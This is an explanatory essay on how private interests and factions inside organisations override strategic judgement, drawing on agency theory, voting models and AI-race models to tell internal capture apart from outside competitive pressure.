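# When internal factions and private interests override an organisation's strategic judgement

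## What does it mean for internal interests to override strategic judgement?

Organisations act through people who have aims of their own. An executive may want a promotion, the head of a department a larger budget, a founder continued control. Often these aims do no harm, and ambition gets useful work done. But sometimes they sway a decision, and the organisation chooses an option that is worse by its own standards than another it had. Economists study this as an agency problem, political scientists as bureaucratic politics, and management scholars as organisational politics.

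A hypothetical company makes electronic door locks. Its product chief will receive a $200,000 bonus if the new model ships by 1 October. In August, test engineers find that some units stop responding after a power cut, and they estimate a 30 per cent chance of a recall, which would cost $12 million. Fixing the fault would take ten more weeks and lose the company $2 million in holiday sales. The product chief chairs the launch committee and writes the summary its members read. All five members vote to launch. The heads of sales and marketing need the new model to meet their quarterly targets, while the heads of finance and law have not seen the test data and rely on the summary.

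An October launch has an expected cost to the company of $3.6 million (a 30 per cent chance of a $12 million recall), while waiting costs $2 million, so a committee that cared only about the company's money would wait. But the product chief receives $200,000 if the product launches in October. If a recall would cut her later pay by $100,000, her expected loss is $30,000. She can therefore expect to gain $170,000 from an October launch, even though it would leave the company an expected $1.6 million worse off than waiting.

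Her bonus is a private interest, meaning a gain in money, position, reputation or control that goes to a person or group rather than to the organisation. If she and the heads of sales and marketing agree beforehand to hold the date, they form a faction, a group inside an organisation that acts together for goals the organisation as a whole does not share. Strategic judgement is choosing among options by their expected effect on the organisation's own stated goals, which here means comparing $3.6 million with $2 million. Internal capture is a decision that would have been different if the people making it had weighed only the organisation's goals.

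Most of the difficulty is in showing that the decision "would have gone otherwise" without the private interest, because an interest can be present without changing the outcome. If the engineers had put the chance of a recall at 5 per cent, the expected cost of launching would have been $600,000. A neutral committee would have launched too, so the bonus would not have affected the decision.

Real cases seldom include the figures needed to tell how much a private interest changed decisions. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes how Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists to examine elderly or disabled people for competency hearings. They received $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The psychiatrists had a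 clear financial interest in that finding, but the rate may also be high because families brought only clear cases to court. Without a comparison group of psychiatrists on a flat fee, nobody can tell how many of the 570 verdicts would have been different.

### The principal-agent problem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, so they can't be expected to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and develops the idea into a theory. *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling* (Edmans, 2021) puts the paper's citations at nearly 100,000.

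Their starting point is an agency relationship. One party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something on the principal's behalf, and hands over some authority to decide. If both look after their own welfare, the agent will not always choose what the principal would have chosen. The principal can narrow the gap but can almost never close it for free. Jensen and Meckling add up the costs in three parts:

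agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and steer the agent, such as by hiring an outside laboratory to test the locks. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, as when the product chief agrees to repay her bonus after a recall. The residual loss is the damage from whatever divergence remains. In the example, which has no safeguards, it is the whole $1.6 million. If a review thorough enough to prevent the bad launch cost $3 million, the owners would do better to accept the loss. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling called a manager's failure to maximise a firm's value "perfectly consistent with efficiency". They also expected the divergence whether a firm faces strong rivals or none.

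The theory fits an owner with one manager better than it fits the launch committee. Jensen and Meckling held that the problem exists at every level of every organisation, and that division heads whom the top manager cannot fully control will divert some resources to their own ends. But they confined their analysis to owners and top managers because duties inside a firm vary widely and contracts rarely spell them out. A committee has several agents, each with a different stake, and it may be unclear who the principal is.

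Principals also create many of these gaps. Someone at the lock company tied a bonus to a date. Kerr lists this as a common management folly, in which executives hope for a commitment to quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects".

### What internal capture is not

Suppose the head of sales has seen five earlier launches with similar faults and only minor trouble afterwards, and puts the chance of a recall at 10 per cent. On that estimate, launching has an expected cost of $1.2 million and is the right choice, because the two options break even at a one-in-six chance of recall. The engineers put the chance at 30 per cent. If both sides are thinking only of the company, they disagree honestly, and the losing side has no grounds to call the decision capture.

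Capture does not require bad faith, so asking people about their motives will not reliably uncover it. OpenStax's *13.3 Political Behavior in Organizations*, a textbook chapter, notes that managers often believe their political moves for their own department serve the whole organisation. The chapter gives no figures, but the generalisation is plausible. A product chief who has spent two years on a lock, talks daily to impatient retailers and thinks of test engineers as worriers may arrive at 10 per cent without thinking of her bonus. If someone with the same evidence and no stake would have said 30, her vote is still part of a capture, though she has not lied. Kerr describes a similar pattern at an insurance company. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones kept quiet, while managers counted complaints and wanted claims settled within two days. New staff soon learned the rule "When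 in doubt, pay it out!", and they could follow it without being dishonest.

An error that everyone shares is simpler. If the engineers never simulated a power cut, all five committee members may believe that the lock is sound, and they will approve a bad launch for reasons unrelated to pay. The economist Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces the distinction to two founders of organisation theory. Herbert Simon asked how an organisation can reach tolerable decisions when its members can take in and work out only a limited amount. James March asked what happens when their interests conflict. Gibbons thinks that understanding any actual organisation requires both questions, and finds March's more useful.

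Groupthink is most easily confused with capture, because in both a bad decision goes through even though people in the room know better. The psychologist Janis, in *Groupthink*, gave the name to what happens when a close-knit group's wish to agree overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. His main case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, set out strong objections in a memorandum but kept nearly silent in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him not to keep pushing, since the President had made up his mind. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

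Janis found too little conflict in groups prone to groupthink. In a captured decision, people have conflicting aims and one side wins, perhaps without the others noticing. A rough test is to imagine the same people deciding without any bonuses or rivalries. They would change a captured decision but not one produced by groupthink. Janis defined groupthink as the non-deliberate suppression of doubt by people who have absorbed the group's norms, and he distinguished it from deliberate silence under threat of punishment. A committee member who says nothing because the product chief controls his next promotion is therefore not an example of groupthink, since he is protecting a private interest.

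Groupthink and the pull of internal interests can be hard to tell apart. When Kennedy's advisers discussed the Bay of Pigs invasion, he let the CIA's representatives, who had planned it, rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it. A reader could see an agency pushing its own project, where Janis saw a group that valued harmony too much. Janis also chose his main cases because they were fiascos, so they are better evidence of what groupthink looks like than of how often it spoils a decision.

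Ordinary bargaining between private interests need not be capture. Suppose the head of sales accepts the ten-week delay on condition that marketing pays for a holiday promotion of the old model, and the product chief accepts it because the chief executive moves her bonus date. Everyone has defended a private interest, but the company has made the choice that a disinterested committee would have made. The OpenStax chapter goes further, arguing that an organisation's survival can depend on a department or coalition that fights an outdated policy. Power inside a firm may also go to the departments it most needs. In a classic study that the chapter describes, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch found that sales and production staff held most of the influence in successful container manufacturers, where delivery and quality mattered most, while sales and research staff held most of it in successful food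 companies. In the less successful firms, influence did not match the needs of the business in this way.

Evidence of politics can be ambiguous about whether internal interests overrode strategic judgement. Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer found that the university departments with the most influence got the most money, and OpenStax concludes that the process was political and not rational. But the researchers measured influence by outside grants, the quality of graduate students and national standing, and an impartial dean might well fund a department on those grounds. It therefore helps to reserve the term "political behaviour" for covert moves, such as withholding information or lobbying in private, as researchers on executive politics tend to do.

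### If a firm is a coalition

All of this assumes that the organisation has goals to measure a decision against. March denied this in a 1962 paper that described the business firm as a political coalition, and again in a 1963 book with Richard Cyert. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote, in a passage that Gibbons quotes. Shareholders, managers, engineers and sales staff want different things, and the conflict among them is never finally resolved. The executive is "a political broker" who cannot end the conflict by paying everyone off and announcing a common purpose.

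On this account, side payments hold such a coalition together, and many of them are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisations at the expense of finance and accounting. It would be odd to accuse the dean of diverting the school from its goal, because the bargain set that goal. Likewise, if the lock company's managers hold their sales force together by promising a new model every October, then shipping in October is one of the company's goals. Graham Allison's model of government, in which policy comes out of bargaining among officials, raises the same doubt about whether there is a national interest apart from what the officials agree on.

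Jensen and Meckling, who supplied the vocabulary of principals and agents, support the objection. They called the firm a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and compared its behaviour with that of a market, which has no intentions. Strategy researchers have still not settled the issue. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* describes growing criticism of models that treat an organisation as one actor.

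The objection is right that an organisation has no mind, but the idea of capture may not need one. A referee can misapply a football league's rules whether or not leagues have desires. Similarly, we can judge a decision against a charter or stated goal that the deciders accepted when they took their jobs. *Structuring the situation* (2023) rests on a similar distinction between the goals organisations assign to individuals and the goals individuals choose for themselves. If the lock company's board has resolved that no product ships with a recall risk above one in ten, we can say the launch broke that resolution without attributing a mind to the company.

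Few charters state their goals so clearly. Official goals are usually ambiguous and aim at acceptance, according to OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, which gives the example of a university that wants to be "the school of first choice". Kerr cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that the vagueness is deliberate and leaves open which of several goals comes first. A goal such as "reliable products and steady growth" would support either vote on the locks. Official goals therefore tend to be inadequate for judging decisions in the organisations where private interests have the most room.

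One alternative to relying on the charter is to look for the goals that actually guide decisions. *Organizational Effectiveness*, by Connolly, Conlon and Deutsch, describes researchers who do this by studying the dominant coalition, the people with most influence over what the organisation does. But if the winning faction's aims count as the organisation's aims, that faction can never be guilty of capture. Watching behaviour does not settle what the organisation's aims are either. Connolly and colleagues imagine a heating system in which one person does the work of the thermostat and another that of the furnace. One might describe the system's purpose as burning as much fuel as possible without passing an upper temperature, the other as burning as little as possible without falling below a lower one. An observer could not tell which of them was right, however long they watched the system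 run.

By a different test, a decision counts as capture if nearly all the organisation's members would have preferred another option had they known what the engineers knew. At the lock company they surely would have, because the launch benefits three executives and harms shareholders, engineers, most of the sales force and the support staff who will take the angry calls. This test is compatible with the firm-as-coalition view because it relies on members' own preferences rather than on the organisation's goals.

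This test works for blunders that enrich a few. It doesn't settle cases where a choice divides the members, as closing a plant or moving money from an old product to a new one generally does. Connolly and colleagues argue that how well an organisation is doing depends on whom one asks, and they cite a comparison of public agencies in which different ways of rating effectiveness gave different results. Somebody also has to decide who counts. Connolly and colleagues point out that any prison with unhappy inmates would rate poorly under a standard based on the satisfaction of the worst-off participants. Nearly everyone can also be wrong. A small group that forces through a painful change against general resistance fails the test, even though it may be the only group taking the stated goals seriously.

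The word "capture" is therefore safest where a specific stated goal and the informed preferences of nearly all members point the same way, as they would at a lock company with a written limit on recall risk. It is least safe in a case like Connolly and colleagues' example of a university where, over the years, federal funding agencies and the scholarly community gain influence while local employers, alumni and the surrounding community lose it. The charter probably allows both the old and the new version of the university, and members disagree about which is better. We can establish who gained from the change and how they brought it about, but not that they betrayed the university's interest.

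## How can a minority interest win inside a decision-making body?

At the lock company, three of the five committee members stood to gain from an October launch, so they could have won the vote on their own. Most private interests start with less support. Economists and political scientists have described several ways a proposal can pass even when it benefits one department in ten and leaves the other nine worse off. Each depends on conditions that an organisation can partly control.

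### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

Suppose four managers at a large company propose a project that would earn each of them a promotion worth $75,000. It would take $500,000 out of a bonus pool that 1,000 other employees share, so each would lose $500. An employee who wanted to stop the project would have to read the proposal, find its flaws and persuade the board. If that took $600 worth of her time, she would be spending $600 to save $500, even if she were certain to succeed. But each manager would have reason to put up to $75,000 worth of effort into getting the project approved.

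The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a project would cost each employee $500. If the employees defeat it, each keeps the money, including those who did nothing. Each would therefore prefer to leave the work to a colleague, and in a large group nobody may do it. Small groups can organise more easily, because one member may have enough at stake to do the work alone, and the members can reward those who help and penalise those who don't. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson called the typical result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

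A board of nine directors is a small group, so Olson's argument explains the silence of shareholders and staff better than the silence of directors. But directors still face a milder version of the problem. A director who spends her weekend checking test data does all the work and shares the benefit with eight colleagues and all the shareholders. An organisation can counter this by paying someone to check, or by making it easier to object. If the company published what the project would cost each employee, and objecting took only $100 worth of time, the employee in the example would have a reason to object as long as she thought her chance of success was better than one in five.

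### Logrolling

Logrolling means trading support, so that each party gets its own project by backing the other's. Suppose departments A, B and C decide by majority vote on three projects, one from each. Every project gives its sponsor 8 and takes 3 from each department, including the sponsor. The sponsor nets 5, the other two lose 3 each, and the organisation as a whole loses 1.

| Projects that pass | A | B | C | Organisation |
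|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's and B's | +2 | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If the departments vote on each project separately, each one fails by two votes to one. But A and B can agree to vote for each other's projects. Each then gains 5 from its own project and loses 3 on its partner's, while C pays for both and gets nothing.

C would now rather join the trading and lose 1 than stay outside it and lose 6. A and B don't want to let C in, but C could break up their pact by offering to back A's project and give A 1 from its own budget if A drops B and supports C. That would leave A with 3, C with 1 and B with −6. No department can be sure of staying in the winning pair, and if each is equally likely to be left out, each loses two-thirds of a point on average. A cautious department may still prefer a certain loss of 1 to a one-in-three chance of losing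 6. If all three are cautious, all three projects pass and everyone is worse off than if nobody had traded.

Vote trading can leave everyone worse off even when each trade benefits both voters who make it. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) recount an example that William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973, with three voters and six proposals. Each voter would get 2 points if nobody traded. Any two voters can swap votes on a pair of proposals, which gives each of them 2 more points, while the third voter loses 6. Once every pair has swapped, each voter has gained 2 points twice and lost 6 once, and ends with 0.

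Logrolling can also rescue good projects. If each project gave its sponsor 10 instead of 8, the sponsor would net 7 while the others lost 6 between them. The majority would still reject each project on its own, although passing all three would leave every department 1 better off. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated logrolling as central to majority voting over a series of issues and were hopeful about its results. Casella and Macé, who reviewed the later theory, are less hopeful, finding that vote trading reliably improves on ordinary voting only under strong and restrictive assumptions. One favourable result is that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone. In the original example, where each project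 gives its sponsor 8, all three departments could agree to cancel everything, but there is no guarantee that they will.

Logrolling works only if the organisation faces several decisions, so that there is something to trade, the partners trust each other to keep their promises, and the people who pay lack a veto. If C could block any project, the pact between A and B would collapse. But *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) found that trading can leave everyone worse off even when decisions require unanimity, so a veto is not a general cure. Putting A's and B's projects into a single vote would not help, because the package would still pass by two to one. Charging each sponsor the full cost of its project would be more effective. A would then receive 8 and pay 9, so it would have no reason to propose the project. The political scientist Jack Snyder explained the overexpansion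 of empires as the result of logrolling on a much larger scale.

### Control of the agenda and of information

The person who decides what a committee votes on can get a similar result without any trading. Suppose the chair of the three-department committee wants all three projects to go ahead. Each project would fail on its own, and a package of all three would also fail because every department would lose 1. So the chair splits each project into two equal phases and puts three motions to the vote. The first motion combines the first phases of A's and B's projects. It passes because A and B each gain 1, while C loses 3. The second combines A's second phase with C's first and passes with the votes of A and C. The third combines B's and C's remaining phases and passes with their votes. All three projects have now passed in full, and every department has lost 1, although each voted in its own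 interest every time.

This follows a result that Casella and Macé attribute to Câmara and Eguia (2017), who also found that the best agenda for such a chair never leaves a majority of voters better off. They assume a chair who knows exactly what every voter wants and can divide projects at will, which few real chairs can do. A chair without such knowledge still gains some power by setting the order of business. In laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, people supported each other's proposals in the hope of getting support in return, but groups approved early proposals more often than later ones. Participants who controlled the agenda put their own favourites first.

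Control of information can matter even more, because it changes what people believe they are voting on. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts point out that executives often have to get their facts from employees whom the decision will affect, and who can distort or omit information.

Sometimes the recipients of a biased report can correct for it. If the lock committee knew that the product chief always reported a third of the true risk, it could read "10 per cent" and infer 30. But it would need to know that she had a bonus at stake and how far it swayed her. If her bonus were secret, the committee would probably take the figure at face value. Milgrom and Roberts think the correction is often impossible, and give the example of the United States Congress deciding on military budgets. Congress knows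 that the armed services may slant what they report, but it can't separate rivalry between services and personal ambition from real concern about national security. Even if it could, it would have to guess which facts the services had kept back.

Disclosing interests therefore helps only up to a point. It would have given the lock committee reason to distrust the summary, but the committee would still have needed the raw data, or a second report from someone with no stake in the date, to learn what the tests had found. A simple protection against a chair who splits and recombines projects is to let any member demand a vote on a whole project by itself.

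### Influence activities

When one person holds the power to decide, a minority only has to persuade that person, not win a vote. Influence activities are staff's efforts to sway the people who allocate resources. They can take a lot of effort away from productive work even when the decision turns out well.

Suppose two division heads want the same $1 million and would use it equally well. If one spends thirty days preparing presentations and visiting the chief executive while the other does nothing, the first will probably get the money. So both spend thirty days. The company loses sixty days of management time and gets the same return as if the chief executive had tossed a coin.

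Milgrom and Roberts argue that a chief executive who announces that she will ignore all lobbying can't bind herself to do so, because some of the people who lobby her will bring information that she would be foolish not to use. Their example is a firm that wants to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one. But when the post falls vacant, the firm would do better to appoint whoever has the best training and credentials for it. The workers foresee this, so they take time from their current jobs to polish their credentials.

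Milgrom and Roberts (1988) compared three remedies. An organisation can limit access to decision makers, change its criteria to favour people who do well in productive work, or pay people directly to use their time as the organisation wishes. In their model, an efficient organisation uses pay only as a last resort. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, adds that managers should have least discretion over choices that matter greatly to individual employees but little to the organisation. In the contest over the $1 million, for example, the company would lose nothing and save sixty days if it gave the money to each division in alternate years.

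These remedies also have drawbacks. A chief executive who meets fewer people will miss some facts, and a firm that promotes by seniority will sometimes put a less able person in charge. Milgrom and Roberts count such losses as influence costs, since the organisation would not need the rules if nobody lobbied. They thought Japanese firms of the time had struck a good balance. Lifetime employment, small pay differences within each age group and promotion largely by seniority left staff with little to gain from lobbying, so firms could safely involve many of them in decisions.

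Corgnet, Martin and Ndodjang tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants lobbied widely when they could, and their organisations performed worse. Performance fell because the people in charge offered weaker incentives when lobbying was possible. Equal pay also worked better with lobbying than without it, which may help explain why many organisations keep flat pay scales that otherwise look wasteful.

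### The threat to leave

A group that would be hard to replace can also get its way openly. Suppose six engineers want the company to choose their design, which will cost $2 million more than the alternative. If they resign, the company will lose $5 million. A board that cares only about the company's money will give in. The engineers changed the costs the directors had to weigh, but the directors still considered only the company's goals, so strictly speaking this is not internal capture. That conclusion may not hold if the directors are wrong about the $5 million, or if some of them plan to leave with the engineers.

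The engineers' threat to leave works only if they have somewhere to go and the board believes they will leave. Milgrom and Roberts describe a case in which the employer may not have believed such a threat. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston was used to paying key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer maintain it as a separate unit.

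Milgrom and Roberts offer two explanations. Tenneco's executives may have seen a chance to cut generous pay and dismissed Houston's warnings, or employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied the bonuses and made an exception too costly. Milgrom and Roberts are interpreting a single case and don't claim to know which explanation is right. If it was envy, the many people who could complain had more influence than the few who could leave, and the company suffered as a result.

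An organisation is less vulnerable to a group's threat to leave when several people can do each important job and every group has written down what it knows. It is most vulnerable when a whole team can move together to a rival. In November 2023, most employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive.

### Gambling for resurrection

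Sometimes the minority is one person who has the power to act but is about to lose it. Gambling for resurrection is when such a person makes a bet that is bad for the organisation, because only a lucky outcome can save their own position.

Say an executive can wait, which yields the organisation a sure +1, or act now, which yields +10 with probability 0.3 and −20 with probability 0.7. The expected value of acting is

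0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = 3 − 14 = −11

so acting is 12 points worse than waiting. But the board will keep the executive only if the result is at least +5. If she waits, she is certain to lose her post. If she acts, she has a 30 per cent chance of keeping it. Since she is out of a job at +1 just as surely as at −20, the larger loss does not deter her.

Bearing part of the loss might deter her. Suppose she receives a share *s* of the organisation's result, good or bad, and values keeping her post at *V*. Waiting gives her *s* and acting gives her an expected 0.3*V* − 11*s*, so she will act if *V* is more than 40*s*. With a 1 per cent share, she gambles if the post is worth more than 0.4 points to her, and with a 10 per cent share, only if it is worth more than 4. Executives who own a lot of stock therefore have less reason to gamble, though one who values the post enough will still do it.

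Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, used a formal model to analyse heads of state who send troops abroad. A head of state knows far more about the conflict than the public does, so citizens can't tell whether a war was a sensible choice when it began and have to judge the leader by how it turns out. The prospect of losing office deters reckless leaders from starting wars. But it also gives a leader who is losing a war a reason to continue when a well-informed public would end it, because stopping would mean removal. Citizens will also sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision but had bad luck. The model shows that the incentive to continue exists under its assumptions, but not how often leaders act on it.

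Fear of losing a job can also make people too cautious. Milgrom and Roberts note that managers may avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would hurt their careers. Suppose an executive facing the same board and the same +5 requirement can choose between a sure +5 and a venture that yields +30 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The venture has an expected value of 21, but she may well turn it down because it carries a 30 per cent chance of dismissal. The requirement encourages gambling only when the safe option falls short of it.

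Short tenure makes an executive more likely to gamble. If waiting yields +1 every year and the board judges her after one year, she loses her job by waiting. If the board judges her after five years, waiting brings her to +5 and she has no need to gamble. A generous severance payment also makes gambling less likely, because she loses less by leaving. The board could instead judge her choice by what she knew when she made it, but it needs good information of its own to do so. Failing that, it can require a second person, whose job is not at risk, to approve any large bet.

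### When contests between coalitions help

Internal politics has mostly done harm in the examples so far. In a computer simulation, however, Levinthal and Pham (2024) found that it sometimes does better than a leader who weighs every department's interests and picks what is best overall (*Bringing Politics Back In*, *Organization Science*).

The simulated company has three divisions, each in its own market. Headquarters makes one either-or choice about company-wide policy, such as whether to invest in a certain core technology, and another about which measure to judge the divisions by, such as sales growth or net income. Each division makes seven either-or choices of its own, which work out better or worse depending on the company-wide policy. Each division also looks better on one measure than on the other, and a setting called goal conflict, which runs from 0 to 1, determines how much better.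 At 0 the measure makes no systematic difference, while at 1 a division's best possible result on the unfavourable measure is no higher than its worst on the favourable one.

In every period, each division tries changing one of its choices and keeps the change if it performs better. Headquarters then reconsiders one of its two choices. In the political version of the company, each division votes for the option that suits it, and votes are weighted by each division's share of the company's total performance. In the other version, a leader picks the option that gives the highest total performance, taking the divisions' current choices as given.

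When the three markets stayed the same size, the leader did better, and the advantage grew with the level of goal conflict. Politics entrenched whichever division was ahead at the start. A division that began under a favourable measure performed well, gained voting weight and used that weight to keep the measure. With goal conflict above 0.5, the company's random starting measure stayed in place about 85 per cent of the time.

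Levinthal and Pham then let one market grow steadily until, after 200 periods, it made up more than 90 per cent of the company's business. Politics now did better than the leader at low and moderate levels of goal conflict, but the leader still did better above about 0.5.

The leader did worse in those cases because the divisions had spent years fitting their own choices to the old strategy. Switching would hurt the divisions that favoured it and at first bring only a modest gain to the growing one, so the leader, weighing total gains against losses, kept waiting. Ideally the company would have switched once the markets that the old strategy served badly made up half its business. With goal conflict below 0.4, the leader waited until they made up more than 75 per cent, whereas the political company switched at 60 to 65 per cent. It moved sooner because the growing division and its allies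 needed only enough weight to outvote the others, and didn't have to show that the company as a whole would gain immediately.

The result depends on the leader testing one change at a time without foreseeing how the divisions will adapt afterwards. When Levinthal and Pham removed the divisions' ability to adapt, the leader did better than politics at every level of goal conflict. A leader who could anticipate how the divisions would adapt might also do better, but Levinthal and Pham did not test this.

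The kind of politics also matters. In the simulation, a division that brings in more of the company's profit gets more say. When Levinthal and Pham instead gave every division an equal vote, the company coped much worse with the changing market than under either of the other systems. They also left out logrolling, and their divisions cannot hide a test result or rig an agenda. The simulation therefore supports letting a growing division openly outvote an older one, but not the kind of influence the product chief at the lock company gained by writing the only summary that the heads of finance and law would read.

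## How does this differ from pressure by outside competitors, and how can the two be told apart?

Suppose another lock maker is about to launch in October, and the company expects to lose a further $3 million in sales if its own model arrives ten weeks later. Waiting now costs $5 million, against an expected $3.6 million for launching with the fault. A committee that cared only about the company's money would launch, with or without the product chief's bonus. This is external competitive pressure, in which rivals create incentives that would push even a united, loyal leadership towards the same choice.

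### A race in which everyone is loyal

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitive pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

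A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working system, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working system. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would take every precaution, since it would finish first anyway. With rivals, and with nobody knowing how capable any team is, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time without the cut, and in those cases the added risk costs it ε/*n* overall. The team stops cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives

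*s* = µ/(*en*)

or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, both would take every precaution.

In the two-team case, caution falls step by step. If one team takes every precaution, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The first team's best reply is about 0.70, the next reply is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect if both had stayed fully careful, and nobody inside either team has gained from that loss. A team that returned to full safety alone would do even worse, because it would finish first only one time in eight and expect 0.125.

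Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. In their model, with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if every team knows both. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close also cuts them.

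### What later models change

The teams in that model choose their safety level once, but companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do so. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The threshold rises steadily as safety research advances. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, while a high risk leaves only pacing, in which a leader that gets too far ahead of the threshold pauses. In between, either can happen. Openness helps here, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds.

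That result weakens the defence that "our rivals left us no choice" when the shared danger is large, but economists disagree about the result. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of coming second removes so much of the value of waiting that players race however large the catastrophe would be.

Competition does not always reduce caution. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several firms building competing products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of its investment.

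An organisation may also rush without a rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), even a monopolist keeps developing a dangerous technology until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. If another month's work would raise profits by 4 per cent and carry a 3 per cent risk of ending the business, the monopolist would continue. When two firms can see each other's decisions perfectly, they go at least as far as the monopolist and sometimes further.

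Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the effect of rivalry. In his scenario, three AI companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. To choose the racing pace, a company must accept 8.3 points of added hazard for each month saved. Impatience and the fact that rivals bear part of the harm account for only 0.75 of those points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

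But he assumed how fast the companies would race, then set the strength of competition to produce that pace. The model leaves out interests inside the companies, so anything else that made them hurry would be counted as competition. A founder's wish to be first would fit the numbers equally well.

### When both causes are present

A release decision is the choice of whether, when and with what safeguards to make an AI model available. Suppose that with a rival about to launch, releasing now is worth 40 to the organisation and waiting is worth 30. Without the rival, releasing now is worth 25 and waiting is worth 35. The decision could be made by someone loyal to the organisation or by someone who would privately gain 15 from releasing now.

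| | Loyal leadership | Decider with a private gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival about to launch | Releases now (40 against 30) | Releases now (55 against 30) |
| No rival | Waits (25 against 35) | Releases now (40 against 35) |

The loyal leadership releases early only when the rival is present, while the other decider releases early with or without the rival. Without the rival, the early release is internal capture and leaves the organisation 10 worse off. With the rival, either outside competition or internal interests would have been enough to cause the release, so someone who sees only the release can't tell which one caused it. The release isn't capture in that case, although the decider may never have considered the organisation's interest.

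### Five tests

One test in the table is to look for times when no rival was close. If an organisation keeps hurrying once its competitors have fallen behind, an internal cause becomes more likely. But the monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* also hurries, and loyal leaders may hurry because they are running out of cash or expect a new competitor next year. The test can also miss a private interest, such as a bonus paid only for beating a competitor, because that reason to hurry disappears when the competitor does.

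Leaders' statements about what they would do without rivals are weaker evidence than their actions. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Either decider in the table could say this while a rival is present, but only the loyal one would act on it.

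One can also compare people inside the organisation who have seen the same evidence. If they divide according to what they stand to gain, their stakes may be shaping their judgement. At the lock company, everyone who expected to benefit from October voted for it. But people with different stakes usually have different jobs, and so know different things. A head of sales has a bonus at risk but also knows more about retailers than a test engineer does, and the engineer may be overcautious because she'll take the blame for a fault. People may also choose to work on selling a technology because they already think it is safe. A better comparison is between two engineers on the same team, only one of whom holds shares. If everyone in the room holds shares, their agreement is little evidence that their stakes had no influence.

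It is often easier to establish whether somebody kept bad news from the deciding body, because test reports and drafts survive. A loyal leadership under pressure from rivals would want to know the risk, even if it then accepted it. When a summary leaves out the worst result, its writer may have expected the full facts to change the vote. But every summary leaves something out, and a result that looks decisive after a failure may have been one of fifty minor warnings before it. Capture can also happen openly, when a majority knows the risk and gains from ignoring it.

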